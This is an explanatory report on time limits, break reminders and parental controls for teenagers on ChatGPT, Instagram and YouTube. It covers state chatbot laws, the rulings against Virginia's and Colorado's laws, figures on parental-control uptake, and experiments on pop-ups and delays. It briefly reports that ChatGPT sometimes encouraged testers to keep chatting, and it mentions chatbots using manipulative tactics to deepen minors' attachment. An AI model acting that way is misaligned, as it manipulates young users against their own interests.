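| Total possible in 30 days | 90 hours | 60 hours |
| Night | No push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., with exceptions | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Duration | Five years | At least ten years for most terms |

The two limits would affect different teenagers. One who spends five hours on Instagram every Saturday and Sunday and none during the week uses at most 50 hours in a 30-day month, well within New Mexico's limit. The settlement would cut that teenager off after two hours each day. The settlement's night block is shorter than sleep mode. Between 10 p.m. and midnight, Instagram will be silent but open, so a 13-year-old with time left could scroll for up to two hours past a ten o'clock bedtime.

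Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the settlement on 26 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The first reports that day, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), described it as a proposal that still needed a judge's approval. Her signature started a six-month period for the product changes, which runs until late February 2027. Meta gave no dates for individual restrictions, and Connecticut's attorney general expected them to arrive "over the next year", as Techlicious reported. Parents who want a firm limit in December 2026 may still have to set one through supervision.

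Meta will tighten its own daily limits only if TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable measures, News From The States reported. It will also pay the states a further $5.3 billion if both companies match the payment and accept one-hour daily limits, a night mode and age checks, according to Scientific American. Meta argues that the protections will only have a real effect if its rivals adopt them too. This argument serves Meta's interests, but Biedscheid identified the same problem.

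### YouTube's reminders and the Shorts timer

Since 2021, YouTube has turned on break and bedtime reminders by default for users under 18. In November 2023 it announced that they would fill the screen and appear more often, with a break reminder every 60 minutes unless the user chose another interval. Viewers can dismiss both kinds and keep watching. YouTube's break reminder should repeat during a long uninterrupted session, whereas Instagram's reminder comes after 60 minutes of use each day.

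YouTube also turned autoplay off by default for the same age group in 2021. This may help as much as a reminder, because another video doesn't start automatically when a long one ends. It makes less difference in Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos, where viewers can swipe to the next clip at any time.

In January 2026 YouTube announced a timer that lets parents limit how long a child or teenager scrolls through Shorts each day. It works on supervised accounts, so a parent has to set up supervision first. Supervised teenagers can't dismiss this timer, unlike the one YouTube had introduced for all users a few months earlier. YouTube also began letting parents choose when the bedtime and break reminders appear.

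YouTube said in the same announcement that parents would soon be able to turn off the Shorts feed by setting its timer to zero. It suggested doing this when a teenager needs YouTube for homework. A parent could then raise the limit to 60 minutes for a long car journey.

Even then, the Shorts timer limits only Shorts, not the rest of YouTube. If a parent allows 30 minutes of Shorts, a teenager could use them up by 5 p.m. and then watch three hours of gaming videos, for a total of three and a half hours on YouTube. A daily cap of 30 minutes on the whole service would prevent this, but it would also block a chemistry lesson the teenager wanted to watch at 6 p.m.

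ChatGPT has no comparable control. A parent can't limit idle conversation to half an hour while leaving homework help open, because both happen in the same chat window. YouTube can more easily separate Shorts from longer videos, but the division is crude because watching many of the longer videos is just as idle. Teenagers can also watch YouTube without signing in, and then neither the reminders nor the parent's timer applies.

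## Laws that require reminders or limits

To settle lawsuits, Meta accepted its two-hour limit for teenagers. Some US states have instead tried to require reminders or limits by law. California and New York already have rules for companion chatbots, and Washington's take effect in January 2027. Federal judges have blocked two social media laws, Virginia's one-hour daily limit and Colorado's pop-up notices, because they probably violate the right to free speech.

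### California's break reminder for minors

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to show minors a clear and conspicuous notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. The notice must remind the user to take a break and state that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. The governor approved the law on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

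An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California, wherever the company is based. The operator must provide the notices "by default", which seems to allow a setting that turns them off. The law doesn't specify whether a minor could change that setting without a parent.

The duty covers only users whom the operator knows to be minors, and SB 243 doesn't define what counts as knowing. If a 15-year-old enters an adult's birthday and the company's age checks miss it, the company probably has no duty to send the notices. It is less clear whether the duty applies when a system such as OpenAI's age prediction estimates that someone is under 18. OpenAI could argue that an estimate isn't knowledge, but that would be awkward because it already moves people to its teen version based on such estimates.

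Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a court counted each missing notice as a violation, 30 of them would cost an operator at least $30,000. But the person suing has to show that the violation caused the injury. That could be difficult for a missing break reminder, since a teenager might have dismissed the reminder and carried on anyway.

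From July 2027, operators must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on referrals to crisis services and how they handle suicidal thoughts. The reports won't cover break reminders, so the law won't produce figures on how many minors see a reminder or stop chatting after one.

### Does SB 243 cover ChatGPT?

In SB 243, the California Legislature defined a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The law doesn't name any products, but it excludes some video-game characters and voice assistants, as well as bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance.

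There is a good case that this covers ChatGPT. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company markets it, and ChatGPT sometimes encouraged the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers to keep talking to it. The word "only" also narrows the exclusion for productivity tools, and a teenager may use ChatGPT for company as well as for algebra.

OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT is a general tool and that an occasional friendly answer doesn't amount to a relationship. *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards* (2025), by the law firm Carpenter Wellington, similarly distinguishes companion chatbots from those that are "merely task-oriented". ChatGPT is hard to place in either category. The wording of SB 243 seems to favour including it, but a court would have to settle the question.

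If the law does apply, ChatGPT's reported trigger is stricter than California's in some cases and looser in others. A teenager who chats without a pause should get a reminder after 90 minutes, while California allows three hours. A teenager who is active for only 25 minutes of each hour from 6 to 10 p.m. would not get ChatGPT's reminder, because 75 active minutes in any three hours is too few. California would still require a notice by 9 p.m. if those four hours count as one continuing interaction.

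The institute's tests raise the same problem because SB 243 doesn't define "interaction". The testers got no reminders in three-hour sessions spread across different chats. If an interaction means the whole session, a notice was due around the time those sessions ended. If it means a single chat, switching chats could restart the timer.

ChatGPT's original pop-up didn't mention that ChatGPT isn't human, so that message alone would not meet California's requirement, no matter how early it appeared.

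OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT ten weeks before the governor approved SB 243, and made them more frequent for teenagers six months after the law took effect. This timing doesn't show that the law caused either change.

### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

New York's law uses the same three-hour interval as California's, but its notice doesn't have to mention a break. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires operators to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

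The New York law took effect on 5 November 2025 and protects users of all ages. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but individuals can't sue under it, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out that the law doesn't specify when one interaction ends and another begins, which leaves the three-hour period vague.

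Reminding people that a chatbot is an AI could still affect how long they keep using it. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York lawmaker Bores argued that users can know they are talking to an AI and still start to treat it as human. On this view, an interruption disrupts the growing attachment. That is plausible for someone confiding in an invented character, but a reminder gives a teenager doing chemistry homework no reason to stop.

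Washington's House Bill 2225 also requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the notice must appear at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that, or every hour if the operator knows the user is a minor or the chatbot is aimed at minors. A 14-year-old who chats from 6 to 10 p.m. could see this notice several times without getting a suggestion to stop.

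| State | Who gets the repeated notice | Longest interval | Does it have to suggest a break? | Can individuals sue? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Known minors | Three hours | Yes | Yes | January 2026 |
| New York | All users | Three hours | No | No | November 2025 |
| Washington | All users | Three hours, or one hour for minors | No | Yes | January 2027 |

Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) reports that Washington's law also requires companies to stop their chatbots from using manipulative tactics to deepen a minor's emotional attachment. This rule may do more than the hourly reminder to limit the time teenagers spend chatting, because a chatbot's replies can undo a reminder's effect.

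It is also uncertain whether Washington's law covers ChatGPT. Nickelsburg's *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to add disclosures to their chatbots under two new laws. But the other law requires large AI companies to make AI-generated content traceable, which may be enough to explain that statement. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) says the companion law excludes general virtual assistants, and OpenAI could try to use that exclusion.

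Oregon also passed a law on AI companions in 2026. It requires a clear disclosure that users are interacting with artificially generated output, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

### Virginia's one-hour limit

Virginia went further with Senate Bill 854, which requires social media platforms to limit users under 16 to one hour a day on each service unless a parent agrees to raise or lower the limit. Platforms must also use commercially reasonable methods to determine who is under 16.

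The law's limit applies to each service separately, so a 14-year-old could spend an hour on each of four apps without exceeding it. The law defines social media by features that let users interact with one another, such as public profiles and lists of contacts. An ordinary conversation with ChatGPT has neither, so the limit probably wouldn't apply to it.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, YouTube and Reddit, sued in November 2025. On 27 February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect, Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia barred the state from enforcing it against NetChoice's members while the case continues. She based her decision in *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026) on what the law omits.

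Virginia exempted services that consist mainly of news, sports, entertainment, online shopping or material chosen by the provider. Giles concluded that the state was therefore regulating speech by its subject and by who selected it. American courts apply their toughest test, strict scrutiny, to such laws. Under that test, the state must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

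NetChoice accepted that Virginia has an interest in protecting children but disputed how the law pursued it. The judge thought the law restricted too much. A minor would need a parent's consent to finish watching a church service on YouTube that ran over an hour, but could watch religious programming of the same length on a streaming service. Adults would also have to show that they weren't minors before reading or watching anything on the platforms.

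Virginia's best argument was that parents stay in charge, since any parent could change the one-hour default. The state compared its law to one requiring concert promoters to turn away children whose parents had forbidden them to go. Giles rejected the comparison because the concert law would enforce a rule that parents had made, while Virginia had made the rule itself and left parents to lift it.

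Default time limits apply even when parents do nothing. This makes them useful to anyone who wants laws to make time limits common, but it is also why Giles objected to the state's limit.

The judge also pointed out that parents can take phones away or use existing controls, and that Virginia could advertise those controls. The state replied that lawmakers had acted because parents weren't using the controls. Giles answered that the question was whether less restrictive alternatives existed, not whether the law would work. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because a control that families ignore does little for the state's purpose. But she also found that the law would probably fail a more lenient test, so Virginia would need to win on more than this point.

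Virginia appealed in March. An appeals court denied its first request to enforce the law during the appeal because the state should have asked the lower court first, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Denies Stay Of Injunction Preventing Social Media Law Enforcement* (2026). The court refused again on 24 August, by two votes to one, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). The state's attorney general, Jay Jones, had argued that the law created only "incidental hurdles" and compared its age checks to those for buying alcohol.

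At an autumn hearing, an appeals judge told Virginia's lawyer that the law had a "big brother atmosphere", according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*. The court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December 2026, so Virginia still can't enforce the limit against NetChoice's members.

### Colorado's notices after an hour or at night

Colorado's House Bill 24-1136 would have let teenagers keep scrolling. It requires large social media platforms to give users under 18 information about how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health. The information must be backed by peer-reviewed research or a collection of sources assembled by the state.

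A platform could either design its own way of doing this under state standards or show a pop-up or full-screen notice. The notice would appear when a user who had given an age under 18 had spent an hour on the platform within 24 hours, or was using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and would repeat at least every 30 minutes. A teenager who opened Instagram for the first time that day at 8 p.m. and stayed until 11:45 would get at least six notices, starting at 9 p.m.

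The law allowed penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and counted each affected consumer as a separate violation. Platforms never had to comply, because Judge William Martínez blocked the section containing the notices on 6 November 2025, eight weeks before the law was due to take effect (*NetChoice v. Weiser*, U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2025).

The main dispute was over which test to apply. Under the Zauderer test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, states have more freedom to require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information as part of a commercial transaction. Colorado argued that its notices qualified because platforms provide a service in exchange for users' attention and data, which the platforms turn into money.

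Martínez disagreed because the notices weren't advertisements, didn't propose a sale, and would require companies to give an opinion on a disputed social and scientific question. Platforms could choose the exact words, but they would still have to deliver the state's message. He therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that Colorado could instead reward companies for giving the information voluntarily or inform teenagers itself, as it had already begun to do with its collection of research.

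Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, objected that school lessons can't replace a message "at the point of use". This is a strong practical argument, because a teenager who learned in class that late scrolling harms sleep may not think of it at midnight, and a notice would at least arrive at the right moment. But Martínez noted that the state had offered no evidence that its notices would work better than informing minors directly, and doubted that a small advantage would be enough.

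Judy Amabile, a sponsor of the law the judge blocked, called it "so benign" in KUNC's *Federal court pauses Colorado law requiring social media warnings for younger users* (2025). A bipartisan coalition of 18 attorneys general backed Colorado's appeal in May 2026, according to *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026) from the California Attorney General's office.

NetChoice argued that Colorado was commandeering websites to discourage people from using them. One of its examples, quoted by the Denver Gazette, was a 17-year-old who would get a warning after watching lectures on YouTube for more than an hour. Opposition also came from outside the industry. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, and others told the appeals court that the message was "neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado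 Warning Label Law* (2026).

Colorado dropped its appeal on 2 December 2026, according to WLF's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026). WLF, a legal group that had supported NetChoice in the case, gave no reason for the withdrawal. The notices remain blocked, but the ruling is preliminary and the appeals court never decided whether Martínez was right.

### Why messages and limits raise different questions

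A required message mainly affects the company, which has to say something it would rather not, while users lose a few seconds. Much of the legal dispute therefore concerns the content of the message, and a state can improve its chances in court by requiring only plain facts. A required time limit restricts what users can read, watch and post, as well as what the company can show them, however the lockout screen is worded. The state has to defend the restriction itself, including which services it covers and whether a milder measure would work.

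This suggests that a notice such as "You have been here for an hour" would be easier to defend than Colorado's, because the time is a fact, while experts disagree about how social media affects a teenager's brain. But a court might not treat the time notice as commercial speech, in which case the lenient test wouldn't apply.

The chatbot laws fall between these examples. New York and Washington require notices that a chatbot isn't human, which is hard to dispute, so those notices have a fairly strong defence. California's SB 243 also requires a suggestion to take a break. Because that is advice, it would probably be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than the statement about AI. The Colorado ruling doesn't settle this, because it concerned a notice about the health effects of social media in general, not one about the product a person is using.

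Limits chosen by parents are legally safer still. Giles accepted that Virginia may enforce a restriction that a parent has imposed. A law requiring chatbots to let parents set quiet hours would fit that reasoning much better than a law closing every teenager's account at 10 p.m. But like ChatGPT's current tool, it would have no effect until a parent acted. Meta's settlement avoids the legal problem in another way, because the company agreed to the limits.

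### Other cases and the law in December 2026

Rulings elsewhere make Virginia's defeat look less certain to last. In June 2026 another federal appeals court revived an Ohio law that requires parental consent before children under 16 can use social media. The court found that NetChoice wasn't the right party to defend young users' rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio’s Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026), whereas Giles had allowed NetChoice to defend them. A third appeals court has let Florida enforce restrictions on children's use of social media, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. In October the same court rejected a challenge to a Georgia law on access for under-16s, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026).

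These rulings don't bind the court that is considering Virginia's limit. But a law that requires consent before a child can use social media at all seems more restrictive than one that allows an hour without it. If the stricter kind can survive, Virginia's might too, although its exemptions for news and sports may still count against it.

The dispute over required messages will continue in other states. NetChoice sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a law that requires warnings on social media, not over the state's companion chatbot notices. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes the law as making websites act as the state's mouthpieces. Minnesota is also defending a warning law, and its attorney general sees "little risk" that it will discourage speech, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026).

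For now, a 15-year-old in Virginia has no state-imposed one-hour limit on Instagram, and a 15-year-old in Colorado gets no health notice at midnight. In California, a 15-year-old should get a break reminder every three hours from any companion chatbot whose operator knows their age, but can dismiss the reminder.

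## How many families use parental controls

OpenAI hasn't published how many parents and teenagers have linked their ChatGPT accounts, or how many families use quiet hours. The nearest comparable counts are for social media and date from late 2022 to early 2024. On Snapchat, at most about 2% of American teenagers had linked their account to a parent's.

### The missing figure for ChatGPT

In its July 2026 post, OpenAI described quiet hours but did not say how many families had set them, although it did report that 18 million people a week use its interactive maths and science features. Its August launch post gave no count of families either. The Reuters story in Geo News on OpenAI's first report about teenage use covers minutes of use, break reminders and study tools, but not linked accounts.

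OpenAI must know how many families use parental controls, because it applies each parent's settings to the right account. It could publish the total without revealing anything about any one family.

A count of linked accounts would overstate how many families use quiet hours, because these stay off until a parent sets them. If parents had linked to 10% of teen accounts and a third of those parents had set quiet hours, only about 3% of teenagers would have a time limit. OpenAI could truthfully announce that 10% of teenagers had parental controls, but many readers would assume that all of those teenagers had a time limit.

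### What social media companies disclosed

The best counts come from written questions that Senator Dick Durbin sent to the companies after a US Senate hearing on online child sexual exploitation on 31 January 2024. He asked how many people used their parental tools. Snap and Discord gave numbers, Meta gave a different statistic, and TikTok declined to answer.

Evan Spiegel, chief executive of Snap, said in *Testimony of Evan Spiegel* (2024) that the company's messaging app, Snapchat, had more than 20 million American teenage users. A month later, in *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel* (2024), he reported that about 200,000 parents used Family Center, the company's parental tool, and that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts through it.

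Dividing 200,000 parents by 20 million teenagers gives one parent for every 100 teenagers. The share of teenagers covered may not be 1%, because a parent can link to several children and two parents may link to the same child. In a group of 100 teenagers, one parent linked to three siblings would cover 3% of the group, while two parents linked to the same child would cover 1% rather than 2%.

The number of linked teenagers, 400,000, is a better basis for estimating use. It is about 0.7% of the 60 million teenagers who used Snapchat worldwide on an average day in 2023. Spiegel didn't specify a country for the 400,000, but the user numbers in the same set of answers are global. If all 400,000 were American, they made up at most 2% of American teenagers on Snapchat.

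Snap's two counts work out to two linked teenagers for every parent, which is slightly odd. Perhaps the company counted every teenager who had ever linked an account but only the parents who were still using the tool. Spiegel described Family Center as a way to see who a teenager was in contact with, so linked accounts didn't necessarily have time limits.

*Questions for the Record* (Citron, 2024) reported that 15,000 parents were connected to 15,500 users under 18 on Discord, a chat service, on 2 February 2024. The tool for connecting them had launched only the previous summer, and Discord wouldn't publish its number of teenage users.

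Citron also said that about 278,000 American users under 18 had changed a default privacy setting during 2023, so Discord had at least that many teenage users. That would put the share with linked accounts below about 6%, and probably far below, because many more teenagers must have left the settings alone.

Fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision by the end of 2022, according to the usually cited figure, which The Washington Post reported in January 2024. Social Media Today quotes the Post as relying on anonymous people familiar with the matter, while Michigan Public (2024) attributes the figure to Meta's internal research. The figure is only an upper limit, so the true share could have been 9% or 1%.

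Durbin's question gave Meta a chance to correct or update that figure. Instead, Meta (2024) replied that more than 90% of American parents and teenagers who started using supervision on Instagram or Facebook were still using it 30 days later. Zuckerberg (2024) had already given the committee the same statistic in his testimony.

This is a retention rate, so uptake could be almost any percentage. If 100 out of 10,000 teenagers start using supervision and 90 keep it, retention is 90% and uptake is 0.9%. If 5,000 start and 4,500 keep it, retention is still 90%, but uptake is 45%.

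TikTok (2024) refused to give a usage figure for Family Pairing, saying it was a privately held company, although Discord, which was also private, answered the question.

| Service | Date of figure | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | To December 2026 | Linked accounts or quiet hours | None published |
| Snapchat | February 2024 | Parents using Family Center | About 200,000 |
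| Snapchat | February 2024 | Teenagers who had linked accounts | About 400,000 |
| Discord | February 2024 | Under-18s connected to a parent | 15,500 |
| Instagram | End of 2022 | Share of teenagers with supervision on | Under 10% |
| Instagram and Facebook | Early 2024 | US supervision users who kept it for 30 days | Over 90% |
| TikTok | March 2024 | Teenagers in Family Pairing | Declined to say |

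All of these figures predate Instagram's Teen Accounts, which may have led more families to use parental supervision there. Teenagers under 16 now need supervision to loosen certain settings, so some have a reason to ask for it themselves. ChatGPT gives teenagers a similar but weaker reason to link their account to a parent's, because some parents with linked accounts can turn off its filter for sensitive content.

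### Why surveys find much higher use

Far more parents say in surveys, including the Family Online Safety Institute's 2025 survey, that they use parental controls than appear in app companies' counts. Both can be right, because a parent who locks a child's phone at 10 p.m. through the phone's own settings is using parental controls but won't appear in any app's count.

Suppose that out of 1,000 families with one teenager each, 500 use the phone's built-in controls and 20 of those have also linked a Snapchat account. The rate of parental control use would correctly be 50% in a survey and 2% in Snap's records. For a parent who mainly wants the phone off at night, the phone's own settings may be the better choice because they cover every app at once. Low use of an app's controls therefore doesn't show that parents have set no limits.

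Surveys may also overstate use. Parents may say they use controls because it sounds responsible, and some will count a house rule, such as no phones at dinner. Others will report a setting they turned on two years ago that was lost when the child got a new phone. Surveys of all parents also include parents of six-year-olds, who probably use controls more than parents of 16-year-olds do.

Company records avoid these problems, but they include a linked account even if the parent never opens the settings again, and they can't show whether a teenager has a second account that the parent doesn't know about.

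Figures on use also depend on the period they cover. A parent who tried a control once and gave up may say yes when asked if they have ever used one. Meta's 30-day figure is little help in estimating long-term use. If 10% of linked families dropped out every month, 90% would remain after 30 days, but only 28% after a year.

### Why so few parents link accounts

Companies have studied the reasons but disclosed little. When the senators asked Snap for its research on whether its parental tools worked, the company said it had surveyed parents and teenagers about their awareness of Family Center and of similar tools elsewhere, but it didn't include the results. This makes it harder to say which obstacles matter most than to list them.

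Some parents don't know the controls exist, and others see no need for them. According to Spark & Stitch Institute, a survey by the Family Online Safety Institute found that over half of American parents feel positive about their teenagers' use of generative AI. Parents who think of ChatGPT as a homework helper have little reason to look for a quiet hours setting. However, many parents in the same discussion also worry about cheating, harmful content and emotional attachment.

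Linking accounts takes some effort even when it goes well. OpenAI's help page covers invitations that expire or go to the wrong address, and accounts that show conflicting information about whether they are linked. These problems are not difficult to fix, but a parent who sends an invitation and finds the next day that nothing has happened may not try again.

Each app also adds to the work. A parent of two teenagers who both use five services would have to set up ten links, each with its own menus and definition of "quiet hours" or "sleep mode". Spark & Stitch calls this "a maze of tools across apps". Meta conceded to the Senate that supervising many apps can be challenging.

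Meta's preferred solution is a law requiring app stores to get a parent's approval before a child under 16 downloads an app. This would put the decision in one place and move much of the responsibility from Meta to the companies that run the stores. It wouldn't do much for time limits, because a parent who approves ChatGPT for homework hasn't limited when their teenager can use it. Teenagers can also use ChatGPT in a web browser without downloading anything.

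The hardest obstacle may be the teenager, who has to agree to supervision on both Instagram and ChatGPT. Snap told the senators that its research had stressed protecting teenagers' privacy and avoiding overly invasive tools, and that families differ in what they find acceptable. Some parents will decide that a limit isn't worth an argument, and others may worry that insisting on one will make their child more secretive.

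This obstacle probably affects which families link accounts as well as how many. A teenager who chats until two in the morning has more reason to refuse an invitation than one who already goes to bed at ten. Even if many families link accounts, quiet hours could still miss many of the teenagers for whom they would make the most difference.

Losses at each step add up. Suppose that 60% of parents have heard of ChatGPT's controls, half of those want them, 70% of their teenagers agree, 80% of those pairs link their accounts and 70% of those parents then set quiet hours. At least half of the remaining families get through each step, but only about 12% of all families end up with quiet hours. These percentages are invented, but they show that uptake can be low even if most parents aren't careless or uninterested.

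Advertising the controls would raise only the 60% figure in this example, and even if every parent had heard of them, uptake would rise to just under 20%. According to Social Media Today, most people never change the settings on social platforms, whether for adverts, feeds or privacy. Low uptake of parental controls would then be part of the same habit, with the added difficulty that two people have to act.

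### What a default reaches

Default settings reach more teenagers than tools that families must turn on, because defaults apply until somebody removes them. Meta told TIME that hundreds of millions of teenagers were in Teen Accounts, which Instagram applies automatically. Instagram's supervision tools had reached fewer than one in ten teenagers a few years earlier. TikTok's default 60-minute limit likewise covers every known teen account, whether or not the family uses Family Pairing.

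Teenagers also tend to keep default settings. Meta reported that 99% of teenagers it had placed on the stricter setting for sensitive content were still on it a year later. Like its figure for Instagram's built-in restrictions, this doesn't measure how the setting affects them. Some teenagers do change defaults when they can. On Discord, 278,000 had done so, about 18 times as many as had a parent connected through its Family Center.

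Break reminders and the filter for sensitive content are on by default in ChatGPT. Study hours and quiet hours must be turned on, and only quiet hours require both a parent and a teenager to act.

Break reminders could reach far more teenagers than parent-set quiet hours. If ChatGPT's linking rate matched the highest estimate for Snapchat, 20 of every 1,000 teen accounts would have a linked parent, and at most 20 would have quiet hours. All 1,000 would have break reminders switched on, although most of these teenagers would rarely stay long enough to see one. ChatGPT's linking rate may well be higher than Snapchat's, because its controls launched amid heavy press coverage of lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. It could also be lower, since many parents may still think of a chatbot as a search engine.

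ChatGPT's parent-set time limits are stricter than its break reminders, but they probably reach few families. The reminders reach nearly everyone, but teenagers can dismiss them. OpenAI chose to design the tools this way. Instagram's planned two-hour limit will be on by default and will block further use.

Even a default setting doesn't apply to teenagers whom the company mistakes for adults. In a 2026 survey cited by the Youth AI Safety Institute, 40% of all American children aged 9 to 17 named ChatGPT when asked about AI chatbots. Some of them are under 13, too young to have their own account. A 10-year-old who uses ChatGPT anyway may have borrowed a parent's account or entered an adult's birthday, and so may not get the teen version.

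## What experiments on reminders and limits have found

Break reminders reach far more teenagers than quiet hours do, so it matters whether a message users can dismiss changes their behavior. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a trial of either tool. The closest experiments come from gambling sites, social media and video games. A message by itself usually had little effect on behavior. People cut back more when they had to wait before an app opened or had chosen their own limit. Studies of limits set by governments have produced conflicting results.

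### Pop-ups in long gambling sessions

Some online casinos interrupt long sessions much as ChatGPT does, with a message that players can dismiss. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) studied a German-language site that showed a pop-up after 1,000 consecutive slot games, or about an hour of play. The original message showed players how many games they had played and asked if they wanted to continue. In September 2013 the site switched to a longer message, which added that few people play so many games, that the chance of winning doesn't rise with time and that a break often helps.

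The researchers drew a random sample of 800,000 sessions from the three months before the change and another from the three months after. Few sessions lasted long enough to trigger the pop-up.

| Message | Sessions that reached 1,000 games | Sessions that ended at once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11,232 | 75 | 0.67% |
| Enhanced | 11,878 | 169 | 1.42% |

Better wording roughly doubled the effect, but players still carried on in about 986 of every 1,000 sessions. The paper gives the share of sessions in which they stopped as 1.39%, although its own counts work out at 1.42%.

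The plain message did have some effect. In an earlier study that Auer and Griffiths summarise, 45 gamblers stopped at exactly 1,000 games when the site showed the pop-up, compared with five when it didn't. A few thousand players had reached 1,000 games.

These shares are much smaller than OpenAI's figure, in which teenagers paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations with a reminder, but the gambling study counted only sessions that ended immediately. Auer and Griffiths would not count a player who stopped five minutes after the pop-up as responding to it, though OpenAI would. At 1,000 games an hour, or 3.6 seconds a game, that player would have played about 83 more games. The study's chart stops at 1,010 games, only 36 seconds after the message.

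The study compared two periods on the same site, so it wasn't a randomised trial, and the researchers didn't know the players' ages. They also can't tell which of the added sentences helped, or whether the message worked better because it was longer. Gamblers may keep playing in the hope of winning back money, a reason that teenagers on ChatGPT don't have.

Auer and Griffiths also reviewed research on timing. In one experiment, a pop-up after 60 minutes shortened gambling more than one after 15, 30 or 45 minutes. In another, players were no more likely to stop when the pop-up appeared after 30 minutes instead of 60. They concluded that the best time to interrupt is after about an hour, half an hour earlier than ChatGPT's reminder reportedly appears.

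### A delay before an app opens

An interruption may work better before a session than during one. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) tested a phone app that interrupts users when they try to open another app, such as Instagram. One sec shows a message that encourages them to think, makes them wait briefly and then lets them choose whether to open the other app.

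The researchers followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open an app, and by the end they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. At those rates, someone who started with 100 attempts a week would make 63 by week six and open the app about 40 times. The researchers reported that openings fell by 57% overall.

That figure counts openings, not minutes, and a user who opens Instagram half as often may stay longer each time. The researchers also compared users with their own earlier behaviour, but people who install such an app have already decided to cut back, and some might have done so without it. one sec also has a commercial interest in the 57% figure, which it promotes on its website. Riedel developed the app, and the website lists Grüning as its lead scientist.

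A second experiment tested the parts of the pop-up separately. In this preregistered online test, 500 people chose whether to watch viral clips from social media. The button to back out reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced viewing, but the message asking people to think about their choice did not.

This counts against ChatGPT's break reminders, which consist mainly of a message. Neither button in the 2025 pop-up closed the chat. A button that did would add the feature that worked best in the experiment. It might not help much, though, because hardly anybody pressed the one in the gambling pop-up, and stopping halfway is probably harder than deciding not to start.

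The effect of a delay may also change as people get used to it. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) studied everyday use of one sec and found that people opened their chosen apps less often over time but clicked through the delay in a larger share of cases. For example, someone might try to open TikTok 20 times a day and back out eight times, then months later try 12 times and back out three times. They would then click through in 75% of cases instead of 60%, but open TikTok nine times a day instead of 12. The delay may have become less effective, or the user may really want the visits that remain.

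### The Danish trial with teenagers

The most useful experiment for this age group is the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025). It covered 269 volunteers aged 13 to 17, who had a version of the app one sec on their phones for six weeks. For the first two weeks, the app only recorded their social media use. The authority then randomly assigned each teenager to one of three groups for the remaining four weeks.

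| Group | What the teenager had to do | Change in daily time on social media |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Wait six seconds at each opening, then go in or close the app | Down 36% |
| Planning | Choose a time limit at each opening, then respond to a reminder when it ran out | Down 31% |
| Reflection | Answer two questions about motives and feelings at every fifth opening | Little change |

For a teenager who spends three hours a day on social media, the first two results would mean 65 and 56 fewer minutes a day. TikTok's internal test of its time-limit prompts found a drop of only a minute and a half.

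The heaviest users cut back most, by 42% in the waiting group and 37% in the planning group. Some of that drop may be chance, because a teenager who had an unusually heavy fortnight would tend to cut back afterwards anyway. But heavy users in the reflection group changed much less, so chance can't explain most of it. The result is reasonable evidence against the worry that only moderate users respond to such tools.

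Planning is the closest of the three to a break reminder. When the chosen time ran out, the teenager could close the app or continue by doing a small task, such as waiting six seconds or tracing a pattern, and then setting a new limit. Teenagers closed the app in 3,339 of 7,675 cases, or 43.5%.

That is close to OpenAI's "nearly half", and neither figure comes with a comparison to moments when no reminder appeared. The Danish teenagers had also chosen their own limit minutes earlier, and continuing took some effort. OpenAI chose when ChatGPT's reminder appears, and users can dismiss it with one tap.

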